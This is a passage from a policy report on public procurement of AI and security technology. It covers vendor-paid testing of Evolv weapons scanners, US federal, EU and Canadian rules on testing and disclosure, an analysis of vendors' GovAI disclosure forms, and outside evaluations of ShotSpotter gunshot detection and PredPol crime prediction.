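| Metals that contain no iron, such as aluminium and lead | An evaluator noted that the scanner could not detect them | Missing |
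| Umbrellas and other large harmless items, which NCS4 did not test | They "will" cause false alarms | They "may" cause false alarms |

The public report combined eight scores for detecting different kinds of weapon into an average of 2.7. Knives had scored 1.3, so the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. A school reading the public version could not have known that the scanner missed nearly half the knives in the test.

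Evolv and NCS4 both defended the process. Evolv said it had only offered comments, as was standard practice, and that nobody had altered the scores. It said it had left details out of the public version because they would show people how to get past the scanners, and that customers who signed a confidentiality agreement could read the private version. NCS4 said Evolv had used tracked changes only to give feedback, and that the evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. It also said its reports were not research or "a validation of capabilities".

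The security argument has some merit, because a public list of knives that get through would help someone planning an attack. But it doesn't explain why the public report left out who had paid, and a confidentiality agreement helps only customers who know there is something to ask for. Evolv's claim that it never requested changes to scores is hard to reconcile with the emails. The day before publication, its marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score but replaced another low score with "N/A". It explained that the evaluators had not observed the feature well enough, although its first draft listed ratings from all three.

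A few months after the public report came out, the school district in Utica, New York, installed Evolv scanners in 13 schools for $4 million. On 31 October 2022, a student walked through one with a hunting-style knife and stabbed another student. According to The Intercept's *AI Tries (and Fails) to Detect Weapons in Schools*, the district later spent another $250,000 replacing the scanners in its high schools. Its acting superintendent complained that Evolv wouldn't tell the district which knives the system could detect. There is no public evidence that Utica relied on the NCS4 report, so the stabbing doesn't show that the report led to a bad purchase. But Evolv had test results on knives before the district installed the scanners.

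In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of making false claims about its scanners, including that they would detect all weapons. It also alleged that after a stabbing at one school, officials increased the scanners' sensitivity and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson explained in a statement that a second count in the complaint concerned Evolv's use of the NCS4 report in its marketing.

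Evolv settled at once. The settlement barred it from misrepresenting its scanners' performance or the results of any test, and let certain schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel them. Evolv paid no money and admitted no wrongdoing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) quotes the company as saying the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The terms the FTC announced don't stop Evolv from paying for tests, as long as it describes them truthfully.

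The affair doesn't seem to have stopped Evolv from finding customers. It added 70 in the second quarter of 2026, with growth in education and healthcare, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). These buyers may have run their own trials and liked the results, or they may value catching most guns even if the scanners miss some knives. Still, this growth only weakly supports the idea that reputation alone will discipline a vendor.

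### The case for letting vendors pay

The obvious argument for having vendors pay is that it spares public budgets. Few school districts could run a laboratory, and one test at a vendor's expense can inform hundreds of them. But the savings can be small next to the cost of a bad purchase. The estimated price of the NCS4 test was 0.5% of what Utica spent on its scanners, and replacing some of them cost the district about 12 times as much as the test. A more thorough test would have cost more, and vendors presumably recover some of their testing costs through their prices. The case for vendor payment is strongest for small contracts, where a proper test could cost more than the product.

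Vendors can also pay without choosing the tester. Gujarat adopted a version of the new audit system across the state in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors at random. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price. The trial used a central fund, so it didn't test this exact version. But this version seems likely to keep much of the benefit, because auditors can't win more work by pleasing a factory that doesn't choose them.

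Some defenders go further and argue that having the seller pay works better than the alternatives. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) contends that ratings paid for by issuers give investors a stronger and less biased signal than ratings paid for by investors or sponsored by governments. It notes that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often even in the markets hit hardest by the 2008 financial crisis. The ratings were therefore informative, but agencies can rank bonds in the right order and still grade all of them too generously. An AI buyer often needs to know whether a system is good enough, which a correct ranking doesn't show.

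Some critics of sponsored medical research would keep the sponsors but make them publish all results, good or bad. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reports that Oostrom and another researcher, Dhody, recommend this because trials depend on industry money. A similar rule for AI would have put Evolv's knife results in front of buyers, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, but it would not have fixed the scoring criteria.

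Accreditation might restrain testers whom vendors pay, because they could lose their licence for a dishonest report. The US government already relies on this for cloud services, where vendors hire accredited assessors to check their security. But Gujarat's auditors also had licences to lose, and many filed false reports when nobody was re-checking their work. India's 2025 national environmental audit rules create an agency to certify auditors and monitor their performance, and ban auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit. However, Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) found that the rules don't mention conflicts of interest from how auditors are paid.

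Liability could also help, if buyers or regulators can make a tester pay for a misleading report. In the Evolv case, the FTC took action against the vendor, not the tester, more than two and a half years after the report came out. Legal pressure depends on somebody discovering the problem. In this case, the trade publication IPVM did so using more than 1,000 pages of documents, and it needed the American Civil Liberties Union to defend it against legal threats over what it published.

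## What must sellers prove, and what do they disclose?

A government buying AI can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor supplies the evidence it wants, or until it has run its own test, so it doesn't have to wait for a journalist or regulator to uncover a misleading one. US federal rules now require many documents from AI vendors but let agencies largely decide whether and how to test. EU law lets most vendors assess themselves, while Canada requires expert reviews of some government systems. US cities often request evidence through a standard form, but more than half of the completed forms in one study contained no performance results.

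### The US federal rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued two memos on AI on 3 April 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) sets rules for using AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), signed by OMB director Russell Vought, sets rules for buying it. A third memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December and concerns truthfulness and political bias in large language models (LLMs), the technology behind most chatbots.

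In March 2026, GSA circulated a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Pentagon's buying guidance dates from 20 October, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026).

| Rule | Who tests what | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo on using AI (April 2025) | The agency tests "high-impact" AI before switching it on | The official who accepts the risk, and OMB on request | The agency must fix the problem or stop using the AI |
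| Memo on buying AI (April 2025) | The agency tests bidders' systems where practicable; after award, the agency or the vendor tests | The agency | Depends on the contract |
| Memo on bias (December 2025) | The vendor tests for bias, if the agency asks for results | The agency | Termination, if the vendor refuses to correct a known problem |
| GSA draft clause (March 2026) | The government may test the live system at any time | The government, which may tell the vendor | Suspension; the vendor may also have to pay for removal if it breaks the bias rules |
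| Pentagon guidance (October 2026) | The vendor documents how its model meets the bias rules | Contracting and programme staff | Depends on the contract |

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that decides who qualifies for housing benefit would count, but a chatbot that only answers questions about the benefit might not, even though a wrong answer could stop someone from applying.

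For high-impact AI, the agency must also write an impact assessment, and a reviewer who took no part in developing the system must check the assessment. But that reviewer works for the agency, so the review doesn't meet a strict standard of independence. An official then signs to accept the risk. OMB set no pass mark, so the official decides whether a result is good enough.

The testing duty has several exceptions. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Neither April memo covers AI in national security systems.

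The memo on buying AI demands more of vendors than the other memo does. Agencies must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and each contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system afterwards, perhaps every quarter. Vendors must provide the time and access this takes. An agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but it must supervise them closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce. An agency with no testers can truthfully say that testing wasn't practicable. The contract also can't stop officials from sharing the vendor's results internally, but the memo doesn't require agencies to publish them, so the next buyer may have to evaluate the system from scratch.

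Vought's April memo on buying AI calls for independent evaluations to use data the vendor can't see. But the April memo on using AI lets an agency that can't access the underlying model give its test data to the vendor and ask for the results. A vendor that kept the test questions could train its next model on them, a risk OMB raises elsewhere in the same memo. Agencies that share their test data this way would need to write new questions for every test.

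### Letting vendors test for bias

The December memo carries out a July 2025 executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires LLMs bought by agencies to be truthful about facts and politically neutral. To check this, agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- its policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer built and tested the product;
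- guides for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

If the planned use calls for more, the agency can ask the vendor for its own bias tests and an explanation of its methods. The memo's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. A vendor might ask its model to write a speech for a politician from each party and compare the speeches.

A vendor that chooses the pairs can choose easy ones, just as the chatbot vendor chose its own 500 questions. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for not specifying how detailed the cards must be. Hickok works at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that has campaigned for independent evaluation. She notes that xAI admitted to political bias in its card for Grok 4 but gave no meaningful detail on what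 it had done about it, and that the card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

The gap may be a little narrower than Hickok suggests, because the December memo adds to the April procurement memo. An agency that buys an LLM must still secure the right to evaluate it, but the December memo doesn't require the agency to use that right to check for bias.

Agencies should make the bias requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But an agency that relies on the vendor's tests will probably learn of problems only when its own staff complain, which weakens the penalty. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to set up a way for staff to complain.

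Existing contracts are another weak point. Agencies should add the new terms to them "to the extent practicable", at the latest before using an option to extend. Hickok points out that xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. The memo expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

Departments have since turned the memo into instructions for their buyers. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting officers a letter about the memo in May. The Pentagon's October guidance instructs military buyers, although the memo only encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems. According to Harper, the guidance makes compliance mandatory and supplies three templates. Officials use one to decide which documents a purchase needs, another to tell bidders what to submit, and the third to write the contract terms. Military organisations can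 adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Harper describes documents that vendors must supply but mentions no new testing by the Pentagon.

### GSA's plan for tests that vendors can't see

GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have given the government a much stronger right to test. Officials could have run their own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time, on an AI system in the form that government staff use. Vendors would have had to provide the tools for running these tests, but the government could have kept its questions and methods secret.

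This would stop vendors from tuning their models to the test or publishing only their best run. The draft would also have required vendors to make a reasonable effort to give the government 30 days to evaluate a new version before it replaced the existing model, or 15 days for a minor version. Vendors would have had a week to report any change they noticed that made outputs materially more biased or weakened the model's safeguards.

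But a secret test gives the buyer a lot of power, and the buyer may have its own biases. The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. Under those terms, the government could mark a model down for declining a dangerous request. A vendor that failed the test would have had no right to learn why. If the government then ended the contract over the bias rules, the vendor would have been liable for the reasonable cost of removing the system.

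After industry objected, GSA published a revision on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the changes from the point of view of a law firm that advises contractors. The government must now give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a violation of the bias rules before charging for removal, and the charge is capped. The government must also explain the basis for its finding. Vendors don't have to disclose trade secrets or model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

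Telling a vendor why its system failed is fair and helps the vendor fix the fault, but each explanation also reveals a little about the test. The government could limit what it reveals by describing the type of error and withholding the exact questions.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that more than 75 comments had arrived by the August deadline. Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms, urged GSA to withdraw the whole rule. Commenters also complained that the clause puts duties on the wrong company, since many government contractors build on someone else's model. The revised clause lets contractors rely on a signed statement from the model's developer that it has met the requirements. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, replied in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR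 552.239-7001* (2026) that large developers don't write such statements for individual customers or share their internal testing methods.

This is a good objection to requiring resellers to provide the developer's paperwork. It is a weaker objection to government testing, which needs only access to the finished system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement also suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the leading AI companies itself and publish a list of accepted ones. That could save hundreds of contractors from each asking the same developer for the same evidence.

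Another dispute concerns the secrecy of the tests. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". This suggests that the revision still allows secret tests. Public methods would let vendors prepare and outsiders check whether the government's test was any good, but vendors can also train their models to do well on public questions. GSA could publish the method and some sample questions while keeping the rest secret, as many exam boards do.

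Critics of the industry also object to the clause's "unbiased AI" requirements. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other civil-society organisations welcomed many of the June changes but wanted GSA to remove these requirements because they were ill-defined. The contractors' coalition likewise called words such as "neutral" and "nonpartisan" subjective and untestable. If a requirement is that vague, whoever writes the test for it largely decides what it means.

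The June notice alone does not yet bind vendors to any of this. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) presents the revised clause as a draft for comment, before any formal rulemaking.

### The EU and Canada

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates vendors whether or not their customer is a government. Many of the uses of AI it lists as high-risk are typical of public bodies, such as deciding who receives welfare benefits, grading students or assessing evidence in criminal cases. Before selling a system for a high-risk use, the provider must test it, document its accuracy and limits, and declare that it meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses, the provider makes this assessment without any outside check.

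Biometric systems, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, are the main exception. An outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess them if official technical standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully followed them. The provider normally chooses the notified body, much as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator does the assessment instead. AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through those products' usual checks, which often involve an outside body.

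Providers of high-risk systems must give buyers instructions that state the system's accuracy, and must give regulators the full technical file on request. Providers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, such a fine is a much bigger threat than losing one city's contract. But someone has to notice the breach, and a regulator may find it hard to prove that a self-assessment was too easy.

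The Act excludes AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties for the listed high-risk uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, puts the duty to assess and disclose on the federal department that uses the system. The department rates the system's likely effect on people from level I to level IV. Before launch, it must arrange a review by at least one qualified expert for a system at level II or III, and by at least two for a system at level IV. The experts can come from another government body, a university, a non-profit organisation or a specialist contractor. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it. If the software is proprietary,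 the department must also keep the right to access and test it.

The Canadian rule has two advantages over vendor self-assessment: the vendor doesn't choose the reviewer, and the public can read at least a summary. But the department chooses the reviewer, and it may badly want to launch the system. A peer review also may not test the system, because an expert can review its documents without trying it on new cases.

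### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

Some US cities attach the GovAI Coalition's fact sheet to their solicitations, and the completed forms provide evidence of what vendors disclose. The form has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies use it. The coalition keeps completed forms in a public registry where buyers can search for products, but it mainly checks that the forms are complete, not that the answers are accurate.

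*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 to 3 and settled disagreements by discussion. They used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group. A score of 1 meant the vendor had disclosed little or nothing relevant. The scores measured how much a vendor disclosed, so a good product could score badly. The study also included about 20 hours of interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

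Vendors did best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score on this. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One wrote that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images" without saying what the images showed. Another ten got the middle score. They typically named the kind of data, such as public government web pages, but rarely explained how they got it or whom it represented.

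Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a performance measure. Other vendors gave a figure without describing the test, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't repeat one or fairly compare two products. One vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, but this doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

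In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers would assume the worst about the 21 vendors with no results, so the better vendors among them would publish quickly. Yet all 21 left the figures out, which suggests that buyers don't penalise omissions much, or that many of these vendors have never run a proper test. The form doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but requiring vendors to list every test they have run would help.

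The 39 forms may not be typical. Vendors that deal with a coalition devoted to responsible AI are probably more open than average, so other vendors may disclose even less. But these forms were voluntary and often public, and a vendor might tell a serious customer more in private.

### Why vendors hold back

The vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worried that rivals would read their answers. Rivals can obtain even a form that isn't in the public registry through a public records request. One vendor said that its methods were its "edge" and that it wouldn't put them on the form. Small firms without lawyers were especially cautious.

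Many vendors also don't have the information, because they build their products on larger companies' models, such as GPT-4, and can't see what data those companies used. Federal contractors told GSA the same thing about its clause.

Another reason is that vendors often see the form as an advertisement. The public registry encourages this, because the form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Vendors wrote that their systems would "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless" support. Some buyers also didn't want technical detail. One city's finance specialist said they cared only whether a product solved the problem.

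These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. An accuracy score reveals very little about how a product works, so a rival would gain little from it. A company that builds a housing chatbot on someone else's model can test the chatbot on residents' questions without knowing how the model was trained. The finance specialist could tell from a test on the city's own questions whether the product solves the problem. It seems more likely that vendors leave out results because testing is expensive, because the results are disappointing, or because they can make the sale without them. The interviews can't settle this. They included no large AI developers, and all nine vendor interviewees worked at firms with 200 or fewer employees.

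Kuehnert and colleagues still see a use for the form. They think it works best as the start of a conversation, in which a vague answer shows the buyer what to ask next. For instance, one vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a buyer could follow up by asking what the reviewers check. A privacy specialist at one city described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it.

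They advise the GovAI Coalition not to certify products based on these forms alone. They also recommend that governments combine the forms with independent audits, trials or direct testing, and share their experiences of vendors with each other.

This is sensible advice, although the study didn't measure whether such conversations lead to better purchases. Building trust may make a vendor more candid, but it may also make the buyer less sceptical and slower to reject a weak product. The conversation is likely to be most useful before the city signs the contract, while the vendor could still lose the sale.

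Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that other rules that rely on companies' descriptions of their own systems will have similar problems. The cards that federal agencies must now request closely resemble the fact sheet. But federal agencies have the advantage that they can make disclosure a condition of payment and promise to keep it confidential. It is not yet known whether a legal duty, like the one in the EU's Act, produces fuller answers than a voluntary form.

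### Purchases that skip the questions

A disclosure form attached to a solicitation only reaches vendors who respond to one, and Johnson and colleagues found that the cities they studied usually acquired AI without a solicitation. When staff sign up for a free tool, for example, nobody asks the vendor to disclose anything, and improving the form's questions wouldn't change that.

Federal rules have a similar gap for AI built into other software. Vought's April memo exempts common commercial products in which AI is a minor part, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. GSA's revised clause has a similar exemption and also exempts contracts in which the LLM is incidental to the purchase. Industry groups want wider exemptions. BSA wants them to cover LLMs embedded in any commercial product or service, including cloud services.

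Some exemption is reasonable, since features such as spelling suggestions don't need government testing. But an update can add an AI assistant to office software, and staff may then use it to summarise medical records or benefit claims. If the clause were changed as BSA wants, it could miss a large share of the AI that agencies use. The December memo is stricter on this point because it requires agencies to ask about LLMs even when they are part of another product.

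Governments could avoid much of this problem by basing the testing duty on how they use AI instead of how they acquire it. OMB's memo on use requires testing of high-impact AI whether an agency built the system, bought it or already had it, and Canada's directive does much the same. A city could likewise require a test before its staff use any AI, even a free tool, to decide who gets housing benefit, though it would still have to find out that staff were using it.

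## How has AI sold to police performed in outside tests?

Outsiders have checked several AI products sold to police against what happened afterwards. The vendors' figures usually look much better than the outsiders'. Often this is because the two sides counted different things and the buyer never decided which mattered. It is rarely because somebody invented a number.

### Is the gunshot detector 97% accurate or 9%?

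ShotSpotter is a network of microphones placed across neighbourhoods to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out bangs that could be shots and locates them by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. An employee of its maker, now called SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, normally within a minute. About 170 US cities use the system.

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy for ShotSpotter and paid a consultancy to check the figure. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) reviewed records of about 672,000 alerts from 2019 to 2021 and found an accuracy of 97.69%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) used the same method and found 97.63% for 2022.

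The records belonged to SoundThinking, which counts an alert as correct unless a police customer reports a problem and the company reviews it and agrees. A department that never reports a problem would therefore have a recorded accuracy of 100%.

The consultants tried to measure this weakness. They recalculated accuracy as if the customers who reported errors least often had reported them as often as the customer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy fell by less than 1%, so a few departments that rarely report errors can't explain the high score. But the 10th percentile is still a low level of reporting, and the test can't detect underreporting by nearly all departments. That may well be happening, because an officer who finds nothing on a dark street can't tell the company what made the noise.

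The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers who responded recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 alerts, or 9.1%. Among the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome, the share was 10.9%.

Both figures can be true. Suppose that out of 1,000 alerts, police find evidence of a gun crime after 91 and customers report 30 as errors. Nobody establishes what caused the other 879. SoundThinking counts all 879 as correct, which brings the total to 970, or 97% accuracy. The true accuracy depends almost entirely on what those 879 noises were.

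| If the 879 unresolved alerts were | Alerts caused by gunfire | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All gunfire | 970 | 97% |
| Half gunfire | About 530 | 53% |
| None of them gunfire | 91 | 9% |

This example is slightly unfair to the company because it treats all 30 errors as false alarms. Most of the errors in the Edgeworth data were shots that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place. Reported false alarms made up only 0.36% of alerts.

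SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that a lack of physical evidence doesn't prove that nobody fired a gun. Shooters sometimes pick up their shell casings, and witnesses leave or refuse to talk. This is a fair point, so 9% is not a measure of ShotSpotter's accuracy. But the company also argues that each alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire. A buyer who accepted this could hardly ever find a false alarm, because each alert would count as evidence of its own accuracy.

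SoundThinking also argues that officers would soon stop relying on a system that kept sending them on pointless trips. This is less convincing because officers who find no casings don't know whether the sound was a gunshot or a firework.

### How hard the police look

The share of gunshot-detection alerts that lead to evidence varies widely between cities. VerBruggen collected results from several of them in *Thinking Through the ShotSpotter Debate*, a review published by the Manhattan Institute think tank in October 2025. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, 43.3% of alerts produced distinct evidence of gunfire. In Houston, about 20% led to an offence report, and a pilot in Indianapolis that included a rival system had an evidence rate of 8.2%.

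These cities didn't all count in the same way, but some of the gap probably comes from how thoroughly police search, so Chicago's 9% partly reflects the work of its officers. VerBruggen describes departments where officers take a quick look for victims and leave, and others where they search on foot, sometimes with dogs trained to find casings.

Some evidence suggests that false alarms are more common than SoundThinking's customers report. Winston-Salem confirmed that 1% of its alerts were false, almost three times the share in the Edgeworth data. New York's police classed 5% of their alerts as unfounded in June 2023, about 14 times the Edgeworth share. The New York figure is limited evidence because it covers only one month, and officers can be wrong to call an alert unfounded. Still, both cities' figures come from checking what happened after alerts, while Edgeworth's depends on somebody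 filing a complaint.

Several academics have criticised the 97% figure. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) wrote that the company's way of reporting accuracy and false positives lacks reasonable scientific rigour, and that nobody outside the company has adequately repeated or reviewed its results. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, lists the steps that a developer of such a method should take, including validation tests and error rate analysis, and accuses SoundThinking of largely ignoring them.

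A city can get around the missing evidence by firing guns itself. VerBruggen cites tests in which gunshot detectors identified 70% of the shots in St. Louis, 90% in Las Vegas and over 99% in Charleston. These tests are useful because the testers knew when guns had been fired, but they only measure how many shots a system misses. To measure false alarms, a city would also have to set off fireworks and make engines backfire. It could also ask people outside the company to listen to a random sample of recordings from unresolved alerts, although even experts will sometimes disagree about whether a sound was a gunshot.

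### A performance target that ignored false alarms

New York had written a performance target into its contract, which is more than many buyers do. From March 2022, ShotSpotter had to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in each borough, excluding silenced and very small weapons. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in 2024, gives the formula for the score:

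alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

The formula counts every alert as a real shooting, so false alarms raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed another five. Its score was 105/135, or 78%, below the 90% target. Another 165 false alarms that month would have raised the score to 270/300, or 90%.

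The auditors didn't accuse the company of doing this. But under this contract, a vendor would lose nothing by sending an alert when in doubt, and could lose money by not sending one. The penalty for missing the target was small, though. If a borough's score fell short in at least two months of a quarter, the company owed a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees.

When the auditors counted confirmed shootings instead, they found that police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in the eight months they sampled. In June 2023, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and couldn't resolve the other 771. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on the alerts they didn't confirm. The city had paid $45.4 million for the system by then.

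The police department rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance, arguing that investigators sometimes confirm a shooting later, but it kept no record of how often this happened. It said the real benefit was speed. The auditors found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts an average of 1 minute 38 seconds faster than emergency calls about shots outdoors. Published figures had suggested a gain of about five minutes because they compared ShotSpotter alerts with emergency calls of all kinds, including burglaries. The department replied that callers often hesitate before ringing, so the true gain must be larger. That is plausible, but nobody can measure it from these data.

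The audit also contains some evidence in ShotSpotter's favour. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so the police might never have known about them without the system. SoundThinking says its own analysis shows that the system led Chicago police to more than 800 gunshot victims whom no caller had reported. If outsiders confirmed that number, it would be a much better argument for the product than 97% accuracy.

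VerBruggen concludes that ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, gets police to the scene faster and helps them collect more evidence, but that most studies detect no fall in crime and no rise in the share of cases solved. He notes that many of these studies have wide margins of error. Because a murder costs society so much, an effect too small for them to detect could still justify the price of $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year.

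### What cities did with the results

Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract before it had any of this evidence. It had used the system in parts of four police districts since 2012. In 2018 it signed a new contract covering 12 districts, adopting terms negotiated by Louisville, Kentucky, without holding its own tender. The police asked for an extension in November 2020, nine months before the three-year, $33 million contract expired, and the city agreed in December. The Inspector General reported in August 2021.

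Chicago switched off its ShotSpotter sensors in September 2024, fulfilling a campaign promise by the mayor. Supporters had warned that police would respond more slowly. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times to the most urgent emergencies instead improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* calls this a simple before-and-after comparison that can't show cause. The company is right, since staffing or the number of calls might have changed at the same time. It also notes that the comparison leaves out ShotSpotter's main purpose, which is to find shootings that nobody reports.

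Many Chicago politicians still want a gunshot detector. On 18 November, the city council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a new system or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

In New York, the Comptroller recommended that the police evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing the contract in December 2024. The police said there wasn't enough time, and the auditors replied that almost six months remained. The police went ahead with a renewal, which the Comptroller declined to register in February 2025. The main objection, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), was an extra one-year extension that the original contract didn't allow. The audit wasn't a reason for the refusal, because the Comptroller's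 office can only check whether a contract follows the procurement rules.

Detroit's council voted 5–4 in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). On 2 December, Phoenix approved up to $6.1 million over five years for FireFLY, a rival system.

The evidence on ShotSpotter may not apply to FireFLY, but Phoenix had little other evidence. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, found one outside study of FireFLY, from 2021, which offered "preliminary support" and called for a more rigorous evaluation. A police commander said an internal evaluation found that response times in the targeted areas fell from 18 minutes to 12. He also said that crime had fallen in those areas, but accepted that too many things had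 changed to credit FireFLY with the drop. Buchanan asked the department for its more recent evaluations but had not received them when the article came out, a day after the vote.

### Predicting crime in Plainfield

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software that used past crime reports to predict where and when crimes would happen. Each prediction was for one type of crime during a police shift of nearly 12 hours, in a box on the map about 500 feet across that police could patrol. The company's website quoted a sergeant from Plainfield, New Jersey, who said that a restaurant robbery had happened ten feet from a prediction.

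Journalists at The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked the rest of Plainfield's predictions. They could do this only because they had found Geolitica's predictions for dozens of cities on an unprotected server. They also needed to know which boxes officers had visited, because Geolitica argued that a patrol might deter the predicted crime. Of the 38 police departments they asked, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records.

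For *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), journalists at The Markup took 23,760 predictions from February to December 2018 and removed the 129 whose locations officers had visited. They then looked for reported crimes that matched the type, place and shift of each remaining prediction. To be generous about location, they drew each box 600 feet across.

| | Predictions checked | Crimes reported | Crimes that matched a prediction | Share of predictions that were right |
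|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 139 | 20 | 0.6% |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | 0.1% |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | 336 | 34 | Under 0.5% |

The widely reported score of under 0.5% is harsher than it looks, because Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types. Even if the software had predicted every one of them, over 23,000 of its predictions would still have been wrong, and it would have scored about 1.4%, or perhaps slightly more if prediction boxes overlapped. The score was bound to be low because the company chose to issue about 80 predictions a day for a city of 54,000 people.

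The better figure is the share of crimes that the predictions matched, which was 34 of 336, or 10%. To know whether that is good, we would need to compare it with a simple method, such as drawing the same number of boxes around the blocks with the most crime last year. The Markup suggested that Geolitica did slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but reported crime is so clustered that an experienced officer could also easily beat random guesses. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers believed they could make similar predictions themselves. When her department complained, Geolitica warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

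The journalists could only count reported crimes, and fewer than half of violent crimes are reported to the police, so some of the predictions they marked as wrong may have been right. Results from one small city also may not hold elsewhere. Geolitica didn't respond to the findings.

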